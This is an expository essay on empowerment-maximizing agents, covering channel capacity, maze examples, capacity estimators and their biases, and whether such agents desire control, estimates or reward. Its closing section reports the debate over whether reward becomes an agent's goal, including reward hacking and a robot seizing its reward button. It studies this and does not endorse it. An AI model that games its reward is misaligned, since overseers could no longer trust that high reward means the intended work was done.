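# What an empowerment-maximizing agent wants

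## What empowerment is, and what it means to desire something

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it later perceives. An empowerment-maximizing agent is a program or robot whose design steers it towards situations where its empowerment is large. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a review of the field's early work, introduces the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say it is, even if they had no bottle to open, and they can hardly have compared every course their lives might take with and without one. Salge and colleagues suppose that people use a shortcut, and that they use the same one when they would rather be rich than poor, or free than in prison. In each case, the preferable state is the one that leaves the person able to do more. Salge and colleagues call this preparedness,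 and empowerment is an attempt to measure it.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed this number in 2005, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, as a utility function, meaning a rule that scores situations so that an agent knows which to prefer. Designers usually write a new rule for each task and each machine. The three researchers wanted one that would fit any body in any surroundings, and they noticed a pattern in quite different cases. A high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates, and a player of the board game Othello is better off, other things equal, with more legal moves. They summarized the resulting advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) added the example of a bacterium surrounded by sugar, which lives longer and so can reach more places.

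### Actions, world and sensors

The definition of empowerment starts from a loop in which the agent's action changes the state of the world, the state of the world affects what the agent's sensors register next, and the agent chooses its next action partly based on that reading. Empowerment concerns the part of the loop that runs from the agent's actions through the world to its sensors. Klyubin and colleagues treat this part as a communication channel with the agent at both ends, sending a choice of action and receiving a later sensor reading.

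How much gets through? Information theory answers with mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals on average about another. The unit is the bit, which is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Write A for the action, S′ for the later sensor reading and H for uncertainty (the technical term is entropy). Then

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

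which is the uncertainty about the reading beforehand, minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows which action the agent took.

Suppose an agent has two buttons and can see two lamps. Each button lights its own lamp 90% of the time and the other lamp 10% of the time. If the agent presses the buttons equally often, the lamps carry about 0.53 bits of information about which button it pressed. If it presses the left button 90% of the time, they carry only about 0.21 bits, because an onlooker who guessed "left" without seeing the lamps would usually be right. If it always presses the left button, they carry no information about its choice.

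So mutual information depends on the agent's habits as well as on the wiring. Channel capacity removes the habits: it is the most information the channel can carry, whichever way its inputs are used. For the buttons that is 0.53 bits, and an even split achieves it. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to sensors:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here p(a) is the probability that the agent chooses action a, and the maximum is taken over all possible sets of these probabilities. A can also stand for a whole sequence of actions, fixed in advance, with S′ as the reading after the last action. The effect of an action depends on where the agent is, so each state of the world has its own empowerment, which lets us compare states.

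Empowerment describes what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. Even if the agent always presses the left button, it still has 0.53 bits of empowerment, because it could press the other one. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), a recent attempt to train agents on empowerment, calls this maximum potential empowerment to distinguish it from the control that a particular set of behaviours exerts.

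Empowerment also counts only what the agent's actions cause. If someone takes an umbrella whenever the sky darkens, carrying it will be correlated with rain but will not cause it. To exclude such correlations, Klyubin and colleagues (2008) imagine replacing the agent's controller with a source of pure randomness that picks the actions. Any correlation between those random choices and the sensor readings must then be caused by the actions.

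### The maze

If every action has exactly one outcome, empowerment can be calculated by counting. The action determines the reading, so H(S′ | A) is zero and empowerment is the maximum uncertainty of the reading. The agent reaches that maximum by making all the readings within its reach equally likely. With N such readings, empowerment is log₂ N bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes the general idea as the number of distinct states into which an agent can reliably steer the world. An agent with a hundred actions has zero bits if they all lead to the same reading, and one bit if it can use them to reliably bring about two outcomes that it can tell apart.

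The standard illustration is a maze on a grid. The agent can step north, south, east or west, or do nothing, and if it walks into a wall it stays put. Its sensor registers its position, so its empowerment over n steps is the logarithm of the number of cells it can be in after n moves. On a grid without walls, that number is 2n² + 2n + 1. Klyubin and colleagues calculated most of the figures below for a ten-by-ten maze. The counts of action sequences and the ten-step figure for a grid without walls follow by arithmetic.

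| Steps | Possible action sequences | Open grid | Maze, from worst cell to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 1 to 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 25 | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 1.58 to 3.70 bits |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 cells, 5.93 bits | 3.46 to 5.52 bits |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 cells, 7.79 bits | 4.50 to 6.41 bits |

On the open grid, an agent has 3,125 possible five-step plans, but they end in only 61 different cells, and its empowerment depends on the number of end cells. In a dead end, the agent can only stay or leave by the one open side, so its one-step empowerment is 1 bit. In the maze, the agent can reach 11 cells within five steps from the worst cell and 46 from the best.

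Empowerment counts only outcomes that the agent's sensor can distinguish, as a second experiment in the same paper shows. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the open grid and let the agent push it. When the sensor registers the positions of both the agent and the box, five-step empowerment rises from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits close to it, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. When the sensor registers only the agent's position, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent can push the box just as well.

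An empowerment maximizer moves to the state from which it could do the most. In the version Salge and colleagues describe, the agent computes the empowerment of the state each available action would lead to, then takes the action with the highest result. If an action could lead to several states, the agent averages their empowerment, weighted by probability. In large or continuous worlds it must approximate. In the maze, the agent walks towards better-connected cells until no neighbouring cell scores higher, and it stays there, since doing nothing is one of its five actions. It never goes on to visit the cells it could reach from there. If it looked a hundred steps ahead, it would have no reason to move, because it could reach every cell from any other and all cells would score the same.

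### Reward, value, policy and world model

The maze agent works out its moves as it goes, but other agents learn theirs, mostly through reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trial and error.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in a given situation. The reward signal is the number that a learning algorithm uses to strengthen or weaken the behaviour that preceded it. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect to collect from that state onwards, so a state that gives no reward now may have a high value because of the states it leads to. A world model is the agent's internal representation of what its actions will lead to. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists these elements but treats the world model as optional, because some algorithms find good policies without one.

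In the same textbook, the reward signal defines the agent's goal. In Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent's goal is similarly to choose a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. "Goal" here is a technical term for whatever the mathematics maximizes, which may or may not be something the agent wants.

Empowerment can be the value an agent computes when it plans, or the reward it is trained on. A planner uses a world model to evaluate possible outcomes as it acts, and picks the best. If it values outcomes by their empowerment, it needs no reward signal. The other approach is to train the agent with empowerment, or something close to it, as the reward. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach, with the mutual information between the agent's action and the next state as the reward. Training produces a policy, a learned rule from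 situations to actions, which may not compute empowerment when it runs. In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues wrote that if evolution or some outside process selects agents for their empowerment, an agent need know nothing about the quantity and "would just behave as though it maximizes empowerment."

Salge and colleagues caution that empowerment assigns a number to every state, as a value function does, but is not a value function. An agent that always moves towards higher empowerment does not necessarily maximize any total collected over time.

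### Belief, desire and what a desire is for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Nora, who desires tea. Typically she makes herself a cup. If she can't, she feels the urge to, her thoughts keep returning to tea, and the prospect of it pleases her. Theories of desire differ over which of these is essential. On the most widely held theory, it is the disposition to act.

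Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in direction of fit. A belief is like a statement, which is true if it matches the world, while a desire is like an instruction, which is fulfilled when the world comes to match it. If Nora believes there is tea in the cupboard and there is none, her belief is mistaken. If she desires tea and has none, her desire is unfulfilled but not mistaken. Now suppose a planner in the maze computes that a cell offers 5 bits when it really offers 3. The figure is wrong, so by this test it looks like part of a belief. Whatever makes the agent set off for the cell because of the figure is the better candidate for a desire.

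The object of a desire is the condition under which it would be satisfied. Ordinary speech tends to leave this condition vague. "Nora desires tea" might mean that she wants to drink a cup soon, to drink one some day, or merely to have one in front of her. On most theories, there is a fact about which of these would satisfy her desire. *Desire's Own Reasons* states the general principle that a desire for x is satisfied just in case x obtains. Satisfaction in this sense is not a feeling, so if Nora happily drinks a convincing imitation of tea, she feels satisfied even though her desire for tea remains unsatisfied.

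An intrinsic desire is for a thing for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is for a thing as a means to something else, as most people's desire for a corkscrew presumably is. The same desire can be both, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. The encyclopedia adds a third kind, the realizer desire, for something that would be an instance of what one wants rather than a means to it. If a maze agent does want empowerment, its desire to be in the best-connected cell seems to be a realizer desire, because being in that cell is an instance of having many options.

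### What the agent might want

Suppose an agent reliably heads for the open parts of a maze. There are at least five accounts of what, if anything, it desires. They all fit its behaviour equally well if the maze is simple, its world model is accurate, and its sensor registers everything relevant.

- Control over the world. The desire is satisfied when the agent's actions really could bring about many different states of affairs. This is the natural reading of the word "empowerment", and Klyubin and colleagues introduce the quantity in 2005 as the influence an agent has over the world, as the agent perceives it. It is also the account that brings the agent closest to effectance motivation, the psychologist Robert White's name for the human and animal urge to have effects on the surroundings.
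- Control over the agent's own sensors. S′ in the formula is a sensor reading, and the desire is satisfied when the agent could produce many different readings, whatever lies behind them. A few pages after speaking of the world, the same paper speaks of the control an agent has over its sensor.
- The computed estimate. The desire is satisfied when the agent's own figure for its empowerment is high, whether or not the figure is right. Salge and colleagues note that a poor world model can skew this figure, and *Active Inference* (2026) gives a separate name, subjective empowerment, to the control that an agent believes it has.
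- The reward signal. An agent that learned from an empowerment reward might want the reward itself, and would then be satisfied by a high number however the number came about. This account has no application to a planner that works without one.
- No desire at all. A tendency to end up somewhere is not always a desire to be there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a woman who stutters: she is disposed to act so as to stutter, and it would be odd to conclude that she wants to. An agent's drift towards open cells might be a disposition of that sort, with nothing that would count as its satisfaction.

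## Writing down the quantities the agent has

The rival accounts of what an empowerment maximizer wants point to different quantities, and a test can distinguish the accounts only if those quantities can take different values. The four quantities are the influence of the agent's actions on the state of the world, the capacity of the channel from its actions to its sensors, the estimate of that capacity that the agent or its training algorithm computes, and the reward that the algorithm derives from the estimate. All four can differ even in the machine with two buttons and two lamps.

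Let each button now light its own lamp 89% of the time and the other lamp 11% of the time. An even split of presses again achieves the capacity, and it leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which lamp will light. For someone who knows which button the agent pressed, the uncertainty that remains is

−0.89 log₂ 0.89 − 0.11 log₂ 0.11 = 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.50 bits

so the capacity is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 bits.

### Influence on the world and capacity into the sensors

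The lamps are part of the world, so 0.50 bits measures the influence of the buttons on the world. If the agent has a camera that always reads the lamps correctly, the capacity into its sensor is also 0.50 bits. If the camera mixes up the lamps 11% of the time, its reading matches the button only when lamp and camera both work or both fail. This happens with probability 0.89² + 0.11² = 0.804, and the capacity into the sensor drops to 0.29 bits. With a cap over the lens, the capacity into the sensor is zero, although the capacity from the buttons to the lamps is still 0.50 bits.

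The capacity from an agent's actions to its sensor can be lower than the capacity from its actions to the world, but not higher, because actions affect the sensor reading only through the world. This holds even for a delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent write its own sensor readings, because the box and its settings are part of the world.

Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as combining two ideas from control theory, controllability (how far inputs can steer a system) and observability (how much of the system the sensors reveal). If either is missing, empowerment is zero. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) make the choice of sensor explicit in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. They multiply the future state X by a matrix C, which picks out the components the agent is to control, and measure the capacity into Y = CX. When C keeps every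 component, this equals the capacity into the full state. Researchers who define empowerment directly over future states are in effect using this C, unless they restrict which variables count.

In continuous worlds, the capacity also depends on how finely the agent can tell states apart. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) simulated pendulums and bicycles, where almost every sequence of actions ends in a slightly different state, so with unlimited precision every state would have the maximum empowerment. They therefore added random noise, which they interpret as the limited resolution of real actions or sensors. With too little noise, empowerment stays close to its maximum everywhere, and with too much, the effects of different actions blur together. They set the amount by trial and error for each task, so even the true capacity in such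 a simulation depends partly on the noise level the researchers chose.

### What the agent can tell about its situation

Each state has its own empowerment, but an agent may not know which state it is in. Salge and colleagues handle this with three related definitions. Average state-dependent empowerment, written E(R), is the mean of the empowerment of all the states, weighted by how likely each state is. An agent with limited senses may only be able to recognize a context k, such as being somewhere in the north of a maze. It must then work with the outcome probabilities averaged over the states that k leaves open. The capacity of that blended channel, averaged over contexts, is E(K). An agent with no information about the current state has to blend all states together, which gives the context-free value E_free. The three always stand in the same order:

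E_free ≤ E(K) ≤ E(R)

Suppose that in half of all rooms the wires are crossed, so that each button lights the other lamp 89% of the time. The capacity is 0.50 bits in either kind of room, so E(R) = 0.50. An agent that cannot tell which kind of room it is in must average 89% and 11%, so it expects each button to light each lamp half the time, and E_free is zero. Now suppose a label on the wall gives the correct wiring 80% of the time. An agent that reads the label can expect each button to light the lamp the label indicates with probability 0.8 × 0.89 + 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.734, so E(K) is about 0.16 bits.

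Salge and colleagues credit the inequality to Philippe Capdepuy. It holds because, if the agent presses the buttons in a way that doesn't depend on the wiring, an onlooker who knows the wiring learns at least as much about the presses from the lamps, on average, as one who doesn't. Choosing the best way to press the buttons for each kind of wiring can't reduce that amount.

The inequality concerns averages, so an informed agent can still be wrong about the room it is in. Suppose the wires are never crossed, but in half of the rooms the box is unplugged and a lamp lights at random. An agent that cannot see the plug expects its button to work with probability 0.695 and computes a capacity of 0.11 bits in every room. The true capacity averages 0.25 bits over the rooms, so the agent's figure is too low on average, but it is too high in every unplugged room, where the capacity is zero.

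For some contexts, E(K) equals E(R), so nothing is lost. With crossed and uncrossed rooms, the agent needs to know the wiring but not the colour of the walls. Salge and colleagues call the smallest such context optimal. In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues suggested that an agent could develop such contexts from its own sensors and actions, and so come to sort the world by what it can do there.

### Computing the capacity from a model

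The best mix of button presses was easy to find because the buttons were symmetrical. When actions differ, finding the best mix takes a search. The standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto both published in 1972. It needs a complete table of the probability of each outcome s after each action a. For a planner, that table is its world model. The algorithm works as follows.

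1. Give every action a starting probability, usually the same for all. None may be zero, because the algorithm cannot revive an action that starts at zero.
2. For each action, compute a score d. For each outcome, take the logarithm of its probability after this action divided by its probability under the current mix of actions. Then average these logarithms, weighting each outcome by its probability after this action. An action scores high if its outcomes are rare under the current mix.
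3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. (Jung and colleagues and Salge and colleagues use the exponential function here, which is right for natural logarithms. For bits the base is 2.)
4. Average the new scores, using the new probabilities as weights. This is the current estimate of the capacity. Repeat from step 2 until it stops changing by more than a chosen threshold.

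If the algorithm starts with the two buttons at 50% each, both score 0.50 at once:

d = 0.89 log₂(0.89 / 0.50) + 0.11 log₂(0.11 / 0.50) = 0.74 − 0.24 = 0.50

Because the scores are equal, the algorithm leaves the mix unchanged and returns 0.50 bits. If it instead starts with the left button at 90%, the left lamp lights 81.2% of the time, so a left press changes the lamp probabilities only slightly, while a right press changes them much more.

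| Updates made | Probability of left button | Score, left | Score, right | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 1.68 | 0.20 bits |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 1.06 | 0.39 bits |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.48 bits |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.50 bits |

Further updates bring the two probabilities together at one half.

Jung and colleagues give a case where the search matters much more. Of a hundred actions, 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. An agent that tried all hundred equally often would get about 0.08 bits through the channel. The algorithm raises the probability of the last action to one half, which gets the full bit through.

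Empowerment is hard to compute. Even the maze agent has 3,125 five-step action sequences to consider, and Jung and colleagues note that the computation grows with the square of the number of sequences. If the outcomes are camera images, the table is too large to write down.

### When the model is wrong

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds the capacity of the channel the table describes, without checking that the table matches how the lamps behave. A poor world model can therefore skew the result, which is why Salge and colleagues call it the agent's approximation of its own empowerment.

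Suppose a planner's world model puts the reliability of the buttons at 99%. The algorithm returns

1 + 0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01 = 1 − 0.014 − 0.066 = 0.92 bits

which is nearly twice the true value. A model that puts the reliability at 75% gives 0.19 bits, so the error can go either way. A model that has the wires crossed, with each button lighting the wrong lamp 89% of the time, gives exactly 0.50. The planner then has the right figure for how much control it has and the wrong idea of how to use it.

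The agent that did not know how its room was wired had a correct model but incomplete information, and its figure came out low on average. A planner with a mistaken model has no such protection against overestimating.

An agent that learns its own model can overestimate its empowerment. Jung and colleagues had an agent learn to predict one step ahead, then chained the predictions to look several steps ahead, keeping only the most likely state at each step and dropping the uncertainty around it. They point out that this tends to underestimate the spread of the final prediction, though they judged the error negligible over the three to five steps they used. Underestimating the spread usually makes outcomes look easier to tell apart than they are, which raises the empowerment estimate.

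They also raised the figure on purpose, to get the agent to explore. They moved each action's score towards the highest possible value of empowerment, and moved it further the less certain the model was about that action's result. For two buttons, the highest possible value is 1 bit. If the computed value is 0.50 and the model's uncertainty is halfway up its scale, the score is 0.50 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.75. The agent chooses its actions by this score, which is neither the true empowerment nor the agent's best estimate of it.

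### A bound that uses real transitions

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to do without the table. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so the amount that the button tells an onlooker about the lamp is also the amount that the lamp tells an onlooker about the button:

I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A | S′)

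The agent picks its own actions, so it knows H(A). The other term, the uncertainty that remains about the action once the outcome is known, equals −E[log p(a|s,s′)]. Here E is an average over real actions and outcomes, and p(a|s,s′) is the true probability that the agent took action a, given that it started in state s and ended in s′.

The agent does not know p. Mohamed and Rezende replace it with a guess, q(a|s,s′), which a neural network learns from past experience. They call this network the decoder, because it looks at what happened and works out which action caused it. The result is the quantity

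H(A) + E[log q(a|s,s′)]

Using a wrong q in place of p can only lower this figure. The amount lost is the average of log(p/q), weighted by p, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from p. It is never negative, because log₂ x is at most (x − 1)/ln 2 for any positive x. Setting x = q/p and averaging with the weights p turns the right-hand side into the sum of the q's minus the sum of the p's, divided by ln 2. Both sums are one, so this is zero. The average of log(q/p) is therefore at most zero, and the average of log(p/q) is at least zero. The figure is exact only when q equals p. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) and *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) both give this expression for the shortfall.

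For the buttons, pressed equally often, H(A) is 1 bit and p gives the right button probability 0.89. A cautious decoder that always gives the right button 0.75 yields

1 + 0.89 log₂ 0.75 + 0.11 log₂ 0.25 = 1 − 0.37 − 0.22 = 0.41 bits

and an overconfident one that gives it 0.99 yields

1 + 0.89 log₂ 0.99 + 0.11 log₂ 0.01 = 1 − 0.01 − 0.73 = 0.26 bits

Overconfidence lowers the bound more because this decoder gives the true answer a probability of only 0.01 on 11% of presses, and the logarithm of such a small probability is a large negative number. At a confidence of 0.999, the bound falls below zero, even though capacity can't be negative.

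The planner's 0.92 bits and the overconfident decoder's 0.26 bits come from the same sum with different weights. The planner uses 0.99 and 0.01, the frequencies in its own model. The bound uses 0.89 and 0.11, the frequencies with which the lamps really light. The planner takes both its prediction and the outcomes that test it from the same mistaken model, so the prediction always does well.

| Probability given to the right button | Figure when the model supplies the outcomes | Figure when the real lamps supply them |
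|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.19 bits | 0.41 bits |
| 0.89 | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.92 bits | 0.26 bits |

The bound can also fall below capacity because it bounds the mutual information for the mix of actions the agent actually tries, while capacity is the mutual information for the best mix. If the agent presses the left button 90% of the time, even a perfect decoder gives only 0.20 bits. Mohamed and Rezende therefore alternate between improving the decoder and improving the mix of actions.

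Mohamed and Rezende tested their method on grid worlds of at most 400 states, small enough for the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to find the exact answer. Their own system saw only images of 20 by 20 pixels. In a two-room world, its estimates and the exact values had a correlation of 1.00 and an R² of 0.90. That would fit estimates that have the right relative spacing between states but a somewhat wrong scale or zero point. They remark that the location of the maximum is what matters for choosing actions, and the two methods agreed on that.

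### What finite data does to the guarantee

The proof that the bound never exceeds the true value applies to an exact average over all possible outcomes. An agent has a limited number of transitions, and their average may be higher or lower than the exact one.

Suppose the agent presses its buttons ten times and scores the decoder that assigns probability 0.99 to the button matching the lit lamp. Each press lights the right lamp with probability 0.89, so all ten do in 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 31% of trials. In those trials, the estimate is 1 + log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.99 bits, about twice the true capacity. If the decoder was fixed beforehand, the estimates average 0.26 bits over many trials, so the lower bound holds on average but not for every estimate.

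It fails even on average when the decoder is trained and scored on the same presses. For example, a decoder might have one adjustable number, the probability it assigns to the right button, and set it to the share of ten presses that lit the right lamp. If all ten did, the decoder becomes certain and its estimate is a full bit. Averaged over all the ways ten presses can turn out, the estimate is 0.58 bits, while the true value is 0.50. Scoring the decoder on fresh presses removes this bias, but if the decoder had become certain, a single misfire among them would send its estimate to minus infinity.

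The problem is worse when an agent looks for the highest estimate. If it tests ten identical rooms this way, each with its own pair of buttons, the chance that it estimates a full bit for at least one of them is about 98%. It will then prefer that room, although the room is no better than the others.

Another estimator subtracts the logarithm of an average. A program has to approximate that average from samples, and the logarithm of a sample average tends to be too low, which makes the estimate too high. Poole and colleagues conclude that the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. A third estimator, InfoNCE, trains the decoder to pick the true answer out of K candidates. Its estimates vary less, but they can never exceed log K, so with 256 candidates the estimate is at most 8 bits, however large the true value is. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) reports that estimators of this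 family vary widely from sample to sample, especially when the true mutual information is large. This is a problem for an empowerment maximizer because it seeks out exactly the states where the mutual information is large.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* reports a case of this problem. One version of its decoder took the starting state into account, and empowerment covered every joint and position of a simulated ant. The decoder overfitted to tiny perturbations, and the estimated information rose without producing meaningful behaviour.

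### From the estimate to the reward

The estimate still has to affect what the agent does. The agent can plan with it or train on it as the reward. *Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) mentions a third option, which is to add it to a reward the agent already has. The combined reward can then rise while empowerment falls, if the other reward rises enough.

Mohamed and Rezende suggest another option, rewarding the change in the estimate from one state to the next. Suppose an agent walks from an empty corridor, where its estimate is zero, into the room with the buttons, where the cautious decoder's estimate is 0.41 bits. It stays for ten steps, counting its arrival as the first. The agent collects 4.1 in total if the reward is the estimate itself, but only 0.41, all on arrival, if the reward is the change.

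In larger systems the reward is a less accurate estimate of the capacity. Mohamed and Rezende train another network to output an empowerment figure directly, by minimizing its squared error against a target that comes from the decoder. The output can be too high or too low, so it is no longer a bound. *Scaling Empowered Agents* trains one policy to learn a set of skills, meaning distinct ways of behaving that the agent can choose between, and a decoder to tell from the outcome which skill the agent used. A value network learns to predict the decoder's scores from a given starting state. The average of those predictions over a sample of skills is the reward for a second policy, which learns to go where the reward is high. With exact averages, this reward would never exceed the true empowerment, but the method approximates the averages with learned networks and samples, so the reward may be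 higher or lower than the true value.

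## Finding out how the quantity moves the agent

Two maze agents can take exactly the same steps even if only one of them uses empowerment to choose them. Suppose a planner uses empowerment to work out the best move from each of the hundred cells of the ten-by-ten maze, and an engineer copies those moves into a table. A second program looks up its moves in the table, so it follows the same route as the planner from any starting cell. If someone then deletes the code that computes empowerment, the planner stops working but the table program keeps working. To find out whether an empowerment estimate moves an agent, we therefore have to look at how the agent chooses as well as where it goes.

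### Planners, trained policies and as-if maximizers

A planner computes its empowerment estimate as it acts, so the estimate is a cause of every move, at the moment of the move.

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, the policy that learns to seek out empowered states chooses an action from the current state. The networks that estimate empowerment supply its reward during training, but it can run without them. Training may have given the policy some internal stand-in for empowerment, since that would be one way to act well in many situations. It may instead have produced a set of habits, such as keeping away from walls. If the habits worked everywhere the policy trained, a policy with either one would have earned much the same reward.

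An as-if maximizer may never have been influenced by an estimate of empowerment. A bacterium that swims towards sugar ends up in places where it can do more, and a biologist could calculate its empowerment there. But a rule about sugar is enough to explain the swimming, and evolution kept that rule because bacteria that followed it left more descendants.

Salge and colleagues' behavioural empowerment hypothesis is that evolution produced organisms which, when they have no specific goal, behave as if they were maximizing their empowerment. In the weak version, the organism only has to behave this way, and may use "a suitable approximation". In the strong version, it actually computes empowerment. Salge and colleagues do not claim the strong version for biology, where someone would have to explain how an animal could do the computation. They include it because it matters for artificial agents,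 where an engineer can easily check whether the agent computes empowerment.

The weak version covers two different cases. An animal might have an inner state that rises and falls roughly with its options, such as a sense of being hemmed in, and act on that state. Salge and colleagues describe pain this way. A burned animal moves away because it hurts, without considering its chances of survival, so pain stands in for a concern with survival. A bacterium with a fixed response to sugar has no such stand-in for its options. Both fit the weak version, but only the animal has a state that might count as part of a desire for open options. Salge and colleagues propose to collect evidence on whether empowerment predicts what organisms do, but that evidence can't distinguish the two cases.

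### Having options and using them

An agent that has many options but uses none of them has high potential empowerment and zero effective empowerment, which is the control its behaviour exerts. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) credits the distinction to Philippe Capdepuy and illustrates it with a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. One policy climbs to the top and stays there, because the top offers the most routes. A different set of policies starts at the top and takes the routes down.

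They define effective empowerment with a label Z, which tells the agent which of its skills to carry out, and a future state S₊ that the agent reaches after a random delay:

E_eff(π, s) = I(Z; S₊ | s)

E_pot(s) = max over π of E_eff(π, s)

Here π is the whole set of skills and s is the starting state. Effective empowerment is how much information the future state gives about which skill the agent used, and potential empowerment is the highest effective empowerment that any set of skills could achieve from s. A skill can respond to what happens along the way, unlike the fixed action sequences in the maze.

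The maze planner shows how much potential and effective empowerment can differ. Once it stops in the best cell, its potential empowerment is 5.52 bits, but its effective empowerment is zero because an agent that always does nothing conveys no information through its actions.

The planner gets 5.52 bits by using the mix of action sequences that makes all 46 cells within reach equally likely. Salge and colleagues point out that an empowerment-driven agent acts on a different mix, because it only calculates how it could affect the world. If the maze agent followed the calculated mix, it would miss its best cell 45 times out of 46. So we should not read that mix as describing what the agent is disposed to do or wants to do. The planner's design moves the agent towards having control, and a wish to exercise that control would have to come from somewhere else.

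There is also more than one way to seek potential empowerment. The planner that Salge and colleagues describe is greedy, meaning that it goes for the best next state. The potential empowerment policy that Ji and colleagues define maximizes a sum over all future states, in which each step counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose an agent stands in a room worth 3 bits. A corridor worth 1 bit leads out of it to a hall worth 6 bits. The greedy agent never enters the corridor. If each step counts for 0.9 times the previous one, the two courses are worth

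staying: 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 + … = 30

leaving: 1 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 6 + … = 55

so the agent that maximizes the sum leaves. Both agents have the same accurate figures, and an observer who saw only the greedy one might conclude that it didn't care about the hall.

A greedy agent sometimes passes through states of low empowerment anyway, because it can't stand still. The simulated pendulum that Salge and colleagues describe does this on its way to balancing upright. At those moments every state it can reach next has less empowerment than its current one, so it moves to whichever of them has the most.

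### Whether reward becomes the agent's goal

A policy trained on a reward raises the further question of whether the agent has that reward as its own goal. This is separate from whether a designer can express a goal as a reward, which is the subject of the reward hypothesis. According to that hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing the total of a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) explains that the hypothesis holds only for preferences that satisfy five axioms, one of which requires a ranking of every pair of outcomes, even a walk on the beach and breakfast. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose textbook the paper quotes, treat the two questions as one when they describe the agent as always trying to increase its reward.

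Alex Turner disputes that description in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task without getting the reward. He argues that deep reinforcement learning will not usually produce such agents, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it.

The arithmetic of a simple learning rule makes the point concrete. Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE adjust a policy directly, making actions more probable if high reward followed them. Let an agent walk towards a box with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a stored number that starts at 0, so the probability starts at 0.5. The agent walks to the box and receives a reward of 2, its empowerment estimate there. With a step size of 0.1, the algorithm changes θ by

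0.1 × 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1

and the probability rises to about 0.525. The reward appears in that one line. The next time the agent stands in the same place, it computes a probability from θ = 0.1, and reward has no place in the calculation. A reward of 4 with a step size of 0.05 would have left exactly the same number behind.

Turner gives the example of a robot that a person trains by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is probably processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so the button strengthens those computations. If the robot later works out what the button does, it won't have been reinforced for seeking the button, so it will have no particular reason to seize it. One could ask why the robot wouldn't form the thought "rubbish leads to reward" early on. Turner asks in reply why it wouldn't form the thought "rubbish leads to blue walls" if the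 training room happened to be blue.

He also argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward. If the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but humans mostly pursue other things. The theorems that guarantee a reward-maximizing policy don't show otherwise, he says, because they assume that the agent explores thoroughly, and an agent that tried every action in the real world would soon die.

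Applied to empowerment, the argument adds another possibility for what the agent wants. A policy whose reward rose near a box may have learned only to approach boxes, in which case any drive it has would be for boxes rather than for options or reward.

Turner added a note in 2023 that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn without planning. He accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake, and says in a footnote that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He also had not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model, which already contains a great deal of human thought about rewards.

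Critics have focused on that limit. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern had argued to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments. Some critics argue that a capable model-based learner will work out that its training promotes reward and plan for it. Critics also cite reward hacking, where a system collects the reward without doing the intended task. By Turner's definition, an agent that did this reliably would be a reward optimizer, even if it didn't represent reward at all.

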